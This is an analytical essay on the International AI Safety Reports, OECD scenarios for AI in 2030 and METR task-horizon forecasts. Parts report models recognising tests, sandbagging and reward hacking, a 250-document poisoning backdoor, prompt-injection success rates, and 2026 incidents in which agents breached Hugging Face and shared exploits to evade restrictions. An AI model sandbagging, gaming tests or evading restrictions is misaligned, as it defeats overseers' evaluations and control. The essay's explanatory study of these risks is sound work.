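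Some of the new evidence on biological weapons came from AI companies' own decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI because they could not rule out that their models would help someone make such a weapon, and Google DeepMind because it saw an early warning sign in its own tests. In a separate study, a model did better than 94% of the expert virologists tested at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. This evidence made the risk harder to dismiss than it had been in January, though it does not show that anyone has used AI to make a biological weapon.

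In the article, Bengio and colleagues give two measures of how quickly AI models were improving at hacking. In 2025 alone, the best models' success rate at exploiting known software flaws on the first attempt rose from under 10% to almost 30%. GPT-4.1 had found seven previously unknown flaws, and GPT-5 found 22. Defenders can use the same skill to fix flaws before anyone exploits them, so Bengio and colleagues do not conclude that attackers have gained an advantage.

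The update also reported preliminary evidence from laboratory studies that some models could tell when researchers were evaluating them and changed their behaviour. This problem affects all such tests, because a model that behaves well in a safety test may behave differently in use, and one that deliberately does badly may be more capable than its score suggests.

### The second Key Update, November 2025

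The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed a month later and dealt with safeguards. The January report had stated that no method could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. The update gave a figure for one part of the problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model text designed to get round its safeguards. The success rate of these attacks had been falling for new models, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

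That figure sounds worse than it would for a single attempt. If p is the chance that one attempt works, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, p is about 7%, so the model blocks about 93% of individual attacks. With 50 attempts, the attacker's chance rises to about 97%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but the example shows why a safeguard can work most of the time and still give little protection against a persistent attacker.

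Developers respond by combining safeguards, a strategy called defence-in-depth. Suppose a model's training, a filter on requests and a monitor on its answers each miss one harmful request in ten. If they fail independently, only one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. Bengio and colleagues consider this combination much stronger than any single safeguard. They also cite research in which attackers defeated several layers by designing an attack to break each one. The calculation greatly understates the risk from such attackers.

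Other results suggested that attacks were becoming easier to carry out. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could teach it to misbehave when it received a particular phrase. This number hardly depended on the model's size. In a training set of a billion documents, 250 would be 0.000025%, and a developer would be unlikely to find them by hand.

Open-weight models raised a further difficulty because developers can't monitor how people use them once they are downloaded. These models were now less than a year behind the best closed models, and the gap had narrowed. Researchers had tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others could reverse this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Removing the dangerous material before training looked more promising, though it is hard to be sure that all of it is gone from a huge dataset.

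The update also reported that at least 12 companies had published or announced a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document setting out how they would test and control their most capable models. This was more than double the number at the start of the year. But, like the OECD's policy database, this count mainly shows what organisations have announced. Many of the measures are voluntary, and the frameworks often don't explain how a dangerous capability would lead to actual harm. One study found that companies had kept earlier promises unevenly, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

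The OECD supplied some of the evidence by examining reports from 20 organisations in a voluntary scheme set up by the G7. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls worked. New rules and guidelines in the EU, China and South Korea might produce better information, but most dated from 2025, and Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge them.

### The Report's reception and its emphasis on risk

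The team presented the Report's interim version at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and prepared the full edition for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In a joint foreword, Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, called the Report a global reference point and promised to continue the work.

Their foreword begins with economic growth and better public services, whereas the Report covers only risks. Someone who read only the Report could easily get too gloomy a view of AI. Bengio acknowledges this limitation and says that good policy has to consider both risks and benefits. A safety report can reasonably be this narrow, just as a study of a drug's side effects need not measure how many patients the drug cures, but a government can't use it alone to decide whether a technology is worth having.

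The Report also says little about narrower kinds of AI, such as the systems that screen job applicants or approve loans, and it excludes autonomous weapons. It concentrates on general-purpose AI on the grounds that this kind had advanced fastest and researchers understood its risks least. As a result, some harms already affecting many people get less attention than hypothetical ones. The Report does have a full chapter on bias, however, which draws on evidence from narrower systems.

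The report's dependence on companies for evidence is a more serious weakness. Many of its figures on biological weapons came from OpenAI's tests of its own model. In one set of simulated tasks, o1 scored 100% on mass production and 80% on delivery, but OpenAI had not published enough detail to judge how realistic the tasks were. Asterisks in the reference list mark such sources but do not make up for the lack of better ones. The report itself says that commercial incentives may bias the information companies share, and that evidence from independent evaluators would be especially valuable.

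It is harder to say what governments did with the findings. A minister can welcome a report at a summit without changing any policy, and the Report contains no recommendations against which to check a government's actions. The second full Report followed on 3 February 2026. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), it would inform discussions at India's AI Impact Summit later that month.

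## The International AI Safety Report 2026

The second full Report uses evidence that appeared before December 2025. The writing process changed little, though this time OpenAI reviewed the text and the United States no longer had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel. The Report's scope changed more.

### A narrower subject

The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. They still cover criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy.

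In the foreword, Bengio writes that the team chose to narrow the Report after extensive consultation, because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and a narrower Report would complement other projects, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI.

The argument from uncertainty is good, because a government can get advice on copyright from its own lawyers more easily than it can find out whether a new model would help someone build a weapon. Leaving the other subjects to other projects is riskier, because it depends on those projects covering them. In February 2026 the UN's panel was only six months old, so a government that wanted an up-to-date international review of AI and privacy probably had to wait.

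The report still touches on the dropped subjects. It discusses electricity use as a possible limit on how far developers can scale up training, but not as a source of environmental harm. The chapter on capabilities cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia, a gap that an Ethiopian user might reasonably call bias.

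### Who produces the numbers

The table lists eight of the Report's most prominent indicators.

| Indicator | Value | Who produced the data |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Five of six problems, a gold-medal score | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their own models |
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA) | Over 80% | Google |
| Length of coding task completed | About 30 minutes, at 80% success | METR |
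| People using leading AI systems weekly | At least 700 million | OpenAI |
| Share of people using AI | Over 50% in some countries, probably under 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America | Microsoft |
| Software flaws found in a competition | 77% | A US defence agency |
| Companies with frontier safety frameworks | 12 | The companies themselves |
| Early-career jobs in occupations exposed to AI | Falling | Economists |

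Companies produced the data for five of the eight, which limits who can check the numbers, though it doesn't make them wrong. For example, Bengio and colleagues estimate that about 490,000 people who show signs of an acute mental health crisis use ChatGPT each week. They multiplied two figures from OpenAI: 700 million weekly users, and the 0.07% of them who show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Outsiders have no independent count of either.

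Most of the remaining data on progress comes from a few research groups. Epoch AI, an independent organisation, supplied the charts of benchmark scores, training compute, training costs and AI companies' revenue, and the chart of task length comes from METR's study. Epoch also decides which models count as "notable" in the Report's comparison of countries, where the United States has 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and China has 24.2%. One of Epoch's researchers, Anson Ho, is in the writing group.

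The report probably had few other sources for this data, since few organisations collect it. But if one group compiled all the charts, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### Olympiad problems and half-hour tasks

The models achieved the Olympiad result in July 2025, under conditions like those of the competition. The organisers set new problems every year, so leaked answers are less of a worry than with an old benchmark. However, gifted teenagers can solve these problems in a few hours, and OpenAI used an experimental model it had not released.

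The International AI Safety Report 2026 said that most experts thought AI could not solve mathematics problems that require novel insight. About seven months after its publication, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems vetted by more than 60 mathematicians, left more room for improvement. About a quarter are at Olympiad level, half require graduate-level knowledge, and the rest are research questions that can take a leading mathematician days. The best models scored under 2% in 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 25% in 2025. By September 2026 the top score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The test was designed to challenge AI for years, but it lost most of its value as a measure of progress within months of the Report's publication.

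The coding indicator has a different weakness, a low threshold for success. In their summary of developments, Bengio and colleagues write that agents can "reliably complete" some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" here means 80% of the time, and they acknowledge in the chapter on future capabilities that many professional uses would need a higher rate.

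### How many people use AI

The 700 million figure is OpenAI's count of people who use ChatGPT each week, up from 200 million a year before. It is a minimum for the total number of AI users, because it leaves out people who use only other companies' systems. Elsewhere, the Report gives the total as "almost a billion". Neither number measures how much people rely on AI, since someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as a programmer who works with an agent all day.

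Microsoft estimates that more than 50% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI. The estimates are based largely on anonymised data from Windows computers, which Microsoft adjusts for computer ownership and AI use on phones. That adjustment matters most where few people own a computer.

Suppose 10% of adults in a country have a computer, and 40% of those adults use AI. If the other 90% use AI half as often, the national figure is:

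0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20% = 22%

If they use it only a tenth as often, the figure is 7.6%. Microsoft's method may differ, but any method has to assume something about the people it can't observe. The low figures for poorer countries are therefore less certain than the high ones for rich countries, though the gap is large enough that it is probably real.

Even for the United States, estimates of AI use depend on the question asked. According to one source in the Report, 46% of American workers used general-purpose AI by mid-2025. Another gives usage by sector, ranging from 18% in information businesses to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The figures probably differ because one survey asked workers and the other asked firms. An employee who uses a chatbot without telling their employer would appear only in the survey of workers.

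### The competition behind the 77%

The executive summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 states that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition. The chapter on cyberattacks adds that this placed the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The report seems to combine results from two contests, and the 77% was not a single agent's score.

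The percentage comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran over two years. Seven finalist teams built systems that searched for flaws and repaired them without human help. Axios reported that the finalists had found 77% of 70 flaws "in total", which means the figure counts every flaw that at least one of the seven systems found. The organisers had planted these flaws in real software.

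DARPA later discovered that there were only 63 planted flaws. The systems had found 54 of them, so the correct score is 86%, according to a note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

A joint score can be much higher than any individual one. If seven systems each found a random 25% of the flaws, independently of one another, the share that at least one of them found would be:

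1 − 0.75⁷ = 87%

The real systems must have found many of the same easier flaws, and the best of them probably found far more than a quarter. But the joint score isn't enough to work out how good any single agent was.

The top 5% ranking matches a different event, one of two "capture the flag" contests that Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Players in these contests solve security puzzles. The AI teams ranked in the top 5% of 400 teams in one contest and the top 10% of 8,000 in the other. DARPA's final had only seven teams, so no agent could have ranked in the top 5% there.

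The error doesn't badly mislead readers about AI's abilities. The corrected percentage is higher, and the finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Still, this was one of the few precise numbers in the executive summary of a document with over 100 contributors. It is best to check the original source before relying on a particular figure in the Report.

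Other results in the same chapter show that these skills were uneven. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but solved nothing in one for professionals.

### Safety frameworks and early signs in the labour market

The 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. None of them is Chinese, although 17 Chinese companies made separate safety pledges through an industry alliance.

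Each framework counts equally in this total, although the companies' commitments differ widely. Meta's framework requires it to stop development if a model reaches the highest risk level. At the highest level in NVIDIA's framework, a committee must approve a detailed risk assessment, and this can be the company's own AI ethics committee. Only xAI and Naver list loss of control by name, though several others cover related dangers. The frameworks seldom set numerical limits on risk, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, and there is no standard outside audit of whether companies follow them.

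A survey of 375 AI tools for biology found that only 3% had any safeguards. This figure is less prominent but more informative about safeguards, because other researchers can repeat the survey to see whether the share of tools with safeguards has changed.

Studies of the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment. But other studies found that since late 2022 employment had fallen among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, while it had held steady or grown among their older colleagues. British firms with high exposure to AI had also slowed hiring, especially for junior posts.

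These findings can all be true. If young people make up 10% of an occupation and their employment falls by a tenth, total employment falls by 1%. Growth of just over 1% among older workers would cancel that out, and a study of the whole occupation would show no change in employment.

The weakness in these studies is how they measure which jobs are "exposed" to AI. Most estimate whether AI could do a job's tasks, because data on whether employers actually use AI is scarce. Companies that cut recruitment for other reasons after 2022 would also have hired fewer young people, so the studies may be attributing part of an ordinary hiring slump to AI.

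### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap between test scores and real use affects nearly all the Report's capability indicators, partly because benchmarks don't measure everything users care about. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

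Real work also tends to be longer than a test question. Suppose a model gets 90% on a benchmark of short programming problems, and a project requires solving ten such problems correctly. If the errors are independent, the model's chance of completing the project correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A model that detects and corrects its own mistakes will do better, but the agents of 2025 often failed to do so, and even a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail them.

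These examples suggest that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, which is mostly how Bengio and colleagues describe the gap. For dangerous capabilities, tests can also understate what AI can do. Outside testers have reportedly got stronger hacking performance from some models than developers found before release, by adding software that helps a model plan and use tools. Petrov and Volkov argue that some earlier evaluations dramatically underestimated AI's hacking ability. They propose offering prizes to anyone who can get better results from a model, and the bounties for their two contests totaled only $7,500.

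A government therefore can't correct for the gap by lowering every score. It would do better to discount claims about how useful a system is, while assuming that a determined attacker will get more out of it than its developer did.

### Models that recognise tests

The first Key Update described preliminary evidence that models could detect when researchers were testing them. The second Report describes this as more common and gives examples from OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one example, o3 received a list of tasks that made no sense and wrote that this might be a test of whether it would mark them complete anyway.

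Recognising a test matters if the model then behaves differently. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous knowledge after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. This is called sandbagging. A simple formula shows what a similar effect could do to a safety test, if a model always behaves well when it recognises one:

measured rate of bad behaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

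Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real cases, but recognises 75% of tests and behaves well in those. Its measured misbehaviour rate is 1%. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real cases but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.4%. The developer could then report that misbehaviour had fallen by more than half, although users would encounter it as often as before.

Models can also look more capable than they are through "reward hacking", in which a model finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing the task. Sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, so an evaluator who suspects both doesn't know whether to adjust the result up or down.

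Penalising such behaviour in training can teach a model to conceal it. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, as long as the model keeps writing down what it is doing. The evidence is limited, since many of the experiments are artificial and a model may mention a possible test without letting that affect its answer. Even so, a good result in a safety test is weaker evidence than it was when models couldn't tell tests from real use.

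### A snapshot of a moving field

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "single, comprehensive, and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities". They describe existing reviews, including their own, as static snapshots. There is also no widely accepted way to classify capabilities, so officials have to combine benchmarks that were not designed to be used together. The Report mentions the OECD's AI Capability Indicators as one effort to improve evaluation, but the published ratings were older than the evidence in the Report.

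The cost of a snapshot depends on how fast the thing it measures is changing. For a quantity that doubles at a steady rate:

current value ÷ published value = 2^(age of the figure ÷ doubling time)

According to the Report, the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of about 3.3. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, as later results suggested, the factor is 10. By December 2026, the half-hour tasks in the Report would have become tasks of between an hour and a half and five hours, before allowing for any other error.

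A live version would lose some of what makes the Report useful to governments, because experts from 29 countries can comment on a draft but not on a page that changes every week. A sensible compromise would be to keep the yearly assessment and update a few numbers every month, each shown with its date.

### Loss of control and the incidents of 2026

Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of 2025 still lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. To cause one, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The relevant abilities include working alone for long periods, deceiving people, evading monitoring and making copies of itself.

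The overall judgement survives the Hugging Face breach five months after publication, because OpenAI could still stop its agents, and in any case it concerned earlier systems. But several of the observations that supported it quickly went out of date:

| Evidence up to December 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No reports of AI carrying out a complete cyberattack alone | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days in July |
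| Agents lost track of long tasks | By November, models could finish some tasks that take a person about a week |
| Limited evidence of agents colluding with one another | OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to share exploits and evade restrictions |

In November 2025 Anthropic had already reported that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in a cyber intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points. The incidents are weaker evidence about models copying themselves, which researchers had seen only in certain laboratory settings.

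The July breach also showed that it is hard to treat opportunity as a separate condition. The Report suggests that the danger depends partly on how much access people give an AI system, which is true of a customer service chatbot that can do little but answer questions. But an agent that is good at finding software flaws can gain access that nobody meant to give it. The figures on hacking were therefore a better warning of the breach than the chapter on loss of control, where a reader would have expected to find one.

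The word "current" was also a problem, because an official who read in the Report in July 2026 that current systems lacked these capabilities would have had to remember that this meant systems tested before December. The judgement needed a date wherever it appeared.

### The India summit and the press

The British government planned to showcase the Report at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Like the first edition, the Report contains no recommendations, so its influence on what delegates agreed is hard to trace.

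India, the host country, had somewhat different priorities from the Report's. In a foreword, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties safety to inclusion and calls fair access to computing power and data essential. Neither inclusion nor access fits the Report's definition of an emerging risk. For a country where few people use AI, being left out may be a more pressing worry than losing control of it, and the Report's narrower scope makes it less useful for addressing that worry.

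Some governments also publicised the Report at home. In *International AI safety report 2026*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the findings and names the Australians who contributed.

Press coverage tended to make firmer claims than the Report itself. Bengio and colleagues conclude that techniques for managing risk are "improving but insufficient", while the headline of heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions only that existing practices are insufficient. The same article describes AI as "increasingly impairing" people's ability to make informed decisions. The Report claims that AI use may affect that ability, and much of the evidence is early and mixed. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) lists the environment among the threats the Report covers, though the Report's writers had dropped it.

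A more serious complaint is that the Report, like the first edition, predicts so little. It says that progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and a government can't budget for all four outcomes. Governments must then judge for themselves how likely each one is, which is what many of them would most like an expert panel to tell them.

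## OECD scenarios and expert forecasts for 2030

The same four outcomes appear in an OECD working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which describes what the most capable AI systems might be able to do in 2030 if progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper is the closest the two projects have come to a joint product. Members of the Report's writing team contributed to it, and Bengio was one of nine experts the OECD interviewed. The second Report reprints the scenarios, and the OECD says the paper "contributed empirical foresight" to the Report's safety assessment.

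Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research, interviewed experts, showed drafts to a larger expert group and extended past trends to 2030, using evidence up to October 2025. They assign no probabilities because they don't think the evidence is good enough to dismiss any of the four scenarios. Most of what the interviewed experts expected falls under Progress Slows or Progress Continues. But some found human-level AI by 2030 plausible, others doubted that AI would reach that level even in decades, and all had little confidence in their predictions.

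### What each scenario describes

In the "Progress Stalls" scenario, the best systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025, though developers have made them easier to use. They can quickly do many tasks that take a person hours, but they still invent facts and need detailed instructions. In "Progress Slows", the best systems are useful assistants for clearly defined computer tasks that would take a person hours or days.

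In the Progress Continues scenario, AI systems can do many digital tasks that would take a professional about a month. People give them broad directions and limits, and the systems work out the details. They can learn on the job to some extent, mostly by keeping records and being retrained regularly. In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work and can revise its own strategy when circumstances change. Robots have improved greatly but still lag behind people in most physical jobs.

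Hobbs and colleagues also score each scenario on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, where level 5 is roughly human ability.

| Ability | Rating for late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
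| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scores for Progress Stalls are the ratings for late 2024, although in that scenario AI keeps improving until the end of 2025. They also fit the scenario's description poorly. An AI system that can do "some university level mathematics" gets a 2 for problem solving, even though level 3 on the same scale covers the word problems in school tests. Hobbs and colleagues call the scores hypothetical, and the written descriptions are a better guide to what they had in mind.

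### The arguments for and against each scenario

| Scenario | Historical parallel | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 | Larger models may stop bringing gains, and training in reasoning may not help outside mathematics and coding | Researchers have kept finding better methods, and even weak returns would bring some progress |
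| Slows | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s | Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models takes about 100 times more compute, which gets very expensive | The five biggest-spending US companies were expected to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026 |
| Continues | Computer chips, which doubled in power about every two years for five decades | There is probably room to keep increasing compute until 2030, and larger models have improved reliably | AI still can't learn continually, and new methods may not fix that |
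| Accelerates | DNA sequencing, where costs fell at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 | AI already writes code for AI developers and has found better algorithms for them | Experiments need compute and energy however fast AI writes code, and good ideas may get harder to find |

Much of the disagreement is about whether making models larger still improves them. In 2025 the best evidence that it didn't was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model. It cost $150 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $10 for the older GPT-4o. Yet users who compared answers did not prefer either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 to an updated GPT-4o.

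Benchmarks, however, showed a large improvement. GPT-5 answered 99.6% of questions correctly on a competition for high-school mathematicians, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. Some experts consulted by the OECD thought most users would never notice such an improvement, because they don't ask chatbots to do competition mathematics. Users had also complained that GPT-5 was less warm. Popularity with users is a weak measure of whether chatbots are getting more capable, so it was never very strong evidence of a stall.

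The doubt about reasoning is more serious, because rewarding a model for correct answers works best where a computer can check them. Hobbs and colleagues therefore expected the fastest progress in mathematics and structured coding, and were unsure how far the gains would spread to other work. They also cited an estimate that the compute used for this training, which had been growing about tenfold a year, would in 2026 reach the limit of what developers had, and could then grow only about fourfold a year.

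The case for acceleration depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. In controlled trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, coding assistants helped developers complete 26% more tasks, though another trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Faster coding also speeds up research less when the research has to wait for experiments. If coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before.

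### Eight variants

The main scenarios assume that each ability's rate of progress stays the same relative to the others. Hobbs and colleagues add eight variants in which these relative rates change.

| Variant | Main scenario | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a narrow tool | Stalls | Problem solving rises to 3 |
| Simple AI agents | Stalls | Metacognition rises to 3 |
| Simple robots | Slows | Manipulation and robotic intelligence rise to 3 |
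| Socially limited AI | Slows | Social interaction stays at 2 |
| Forgetful AI | Continues | Social interaction falls to 2; problem solving and knowledge fall to 3 |
| Digital-only AI | Continues | Vision falls to 3; manipulation and robotic intelligence fall to 2 |
| Artificial general intelligence | Accelerates | Every ability reaches 5 |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | Every ability exceeds 5 except the two physical ones, which reach 5 |

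The variants are useful because they distinguish kinds of progress that a single word like "stall" would group together. In the narrow-tool variant, for example, AI gets better at proving theorems but can't combine tasks to reach a larger goal. Having twelve variants also makes the scenarios harder to disprove, because almost any mix of strengths and weaknesses will resemble one of them.

### How METR measures the length of a task

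The most precise predictions in the paper come from METR's research on task horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 16 hours.

METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It uses the geometric mean, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The curve that METR fits to each AI system's results has this formula:

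chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and k measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes, which makes k about 0.83. The formula gives GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance of completing each two-hour task.

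The 2025 study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. The 80% horizon had grown at about the same rate. METR's professionals were new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. On the job, someone who knows the software well might need much less time. The tasks also had clear instructions and results that a computer could score. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work.

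The doubling time appears to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would change all the task lengths by the same factor, so it would not affect how fast the horizons grow. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they should.

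### From two hours to 24 days

Hobbs and colleagues extended METR's trend to mid-2030 for seven kinds of task, using METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) for the starting points. The best AI systems had a 50% horizon of over 12 hours for answering science questions but less than two minutes for operating a computer by sight. Most horizons were doubling every three to seven months. The horizon for self-driving cars, measured by how long a car can drive without human help, was doubling every 20 months.

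For software at 50% success, the paper gives about 4 hours in 2030 if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows and 24 days if it continues. These figures follow from a simple formula:

horizon in 2030 = starting horizon × 2ⁿ

The calculation starts from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes. Late 2025 to mid-2030 is about 56 months, enough for eight doublings if each takes seven months. The horizon would then be 137 minutes × 2⁸, which is about 585 hours, or 24.4 days of 24 hours each.

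In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. The first four take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, about 43 in total, and the fifth would take 20. That leaves time for about 4.6 doublings by mid-2030, which gives 57 hours. In Progress Stalls, there is only one doubling. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so about 15 fit into the period.

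| Scenario | Doublings | Horizon in hours | 24-hour days | Eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Slows | 4.6 | 57 | 2.4 | 7 |
| Continues | 8 | 585 | 24 | 73 |
| Accelerates | About 15 | Over 70,000 | Over 3,000 | Over 9,000 |

The calculation reproduces the published figures only if a day counts as 24 hours. Other numbers in the paper confirm this. For science questions, one doubling from 741 minutes gives 24.7 hours, which appears in the paper as one day. A month appears as 43,830 minutes, which is a whole calendar month, including nights and weekends.

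METR counts only the time a person spends working, so a task of "24 days" would take someone on a normal schedule 73 working days, or about three and a half months. On the same trend, AI would manage a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, around the middle of 2029. A minister who took "24 days" to mean a little under a month would expect that ability a year later than the trend implies.

The choice of a 50% success rate has the opposite effect. Hobbs and colleagues write that AI in the Progress Continues scenario does month-long tasks "with high reliability". But if GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes also doubles eight times, it reaches 111 hours, or about 14 working days. The two problems partly cancel out, so the description of month-long tasks is, by luck, not far from what the trend implies.

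The text also wrongly gives GPT-5's time horizon as 217 minutes. METR's figure is 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, which is correctly listed in the table behind the projections.

The calculation behind Progress Accelerates is the least meaningful of the four. The formula gives tasks that would take one person over 35 years, and if each doubling keeps getting 10% shorter, infinitely many would fit into 70 months. Hobbs and colleagues stop at one-month tasks because they think the measure breaks down beyond that. They also call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each were 3% faster.

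### Forecasts with probabilities

The second Report includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and studies their accuracy. The forecasts put the best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, at 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. AI experts put the chance of AI making six years' worth of progress in two years at 20%, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 8%.

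If forecasters give an outcome a 20% chance, a finance ministry can weigh that against the cost of preparing for it, which it can't do with four scenarios that are all "plausible". Readers can also check a forecast against what happens, which helps them decide whether to trust the forecasters next time.

The forecast for mathematics was much too low. Benjamin Todd reports a score of 94% for September 2026, which is 19 points above the forecast for 2030. This comparison assumes that both figures refer to the same problems, but Epoch AI, which runs the test, also has a separate set of open problems under the FrontierMath name. If Todd's figure included harder problems, the forecast would be even further off. The forecast could be reasonable only if his figure came from a much easier set.

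Todd had predicted 32% by the end of 2026, despite being more optimistic about AI progress than most. Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts found that AI experts expected too little progress and that superforecasters were further off. That is a reason to give more weight to the experts' 20% than to the superforecasters' 8%, though the experts' better record on recent questions may not hold for this one.

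Progress in mathematics may also have been unusually easy to underestimate because computers can check so many of the answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record on Epoch's combined index of mathematics tests but ranked behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index. A forecast that is wrong about one subject may be more accurate about another.

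### Task horizons in 2026

The Progress Stalls scenario, in which the software horizon never exceeds 4.6 hours, already looked doubtful before the paper came out. Cotra, who now works at METR, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at the start of 2026. In February, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower bound of the estimate's confidence interval was above 4.6 hours.

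In January, Cotra forecast that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, this already seemed much too conservative. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week for the newest models, which is at the top of Cotra's range if it means 40 hours.

The next table shows what each scenario implied for November 2026, a year into the OECD's projection.

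| | Software horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours |
| Slows | 6.7 hours |
| Continues | 7.5 hours |
| Accelerates | 7.9 hours |
| Latest measurement | About 40 hours |

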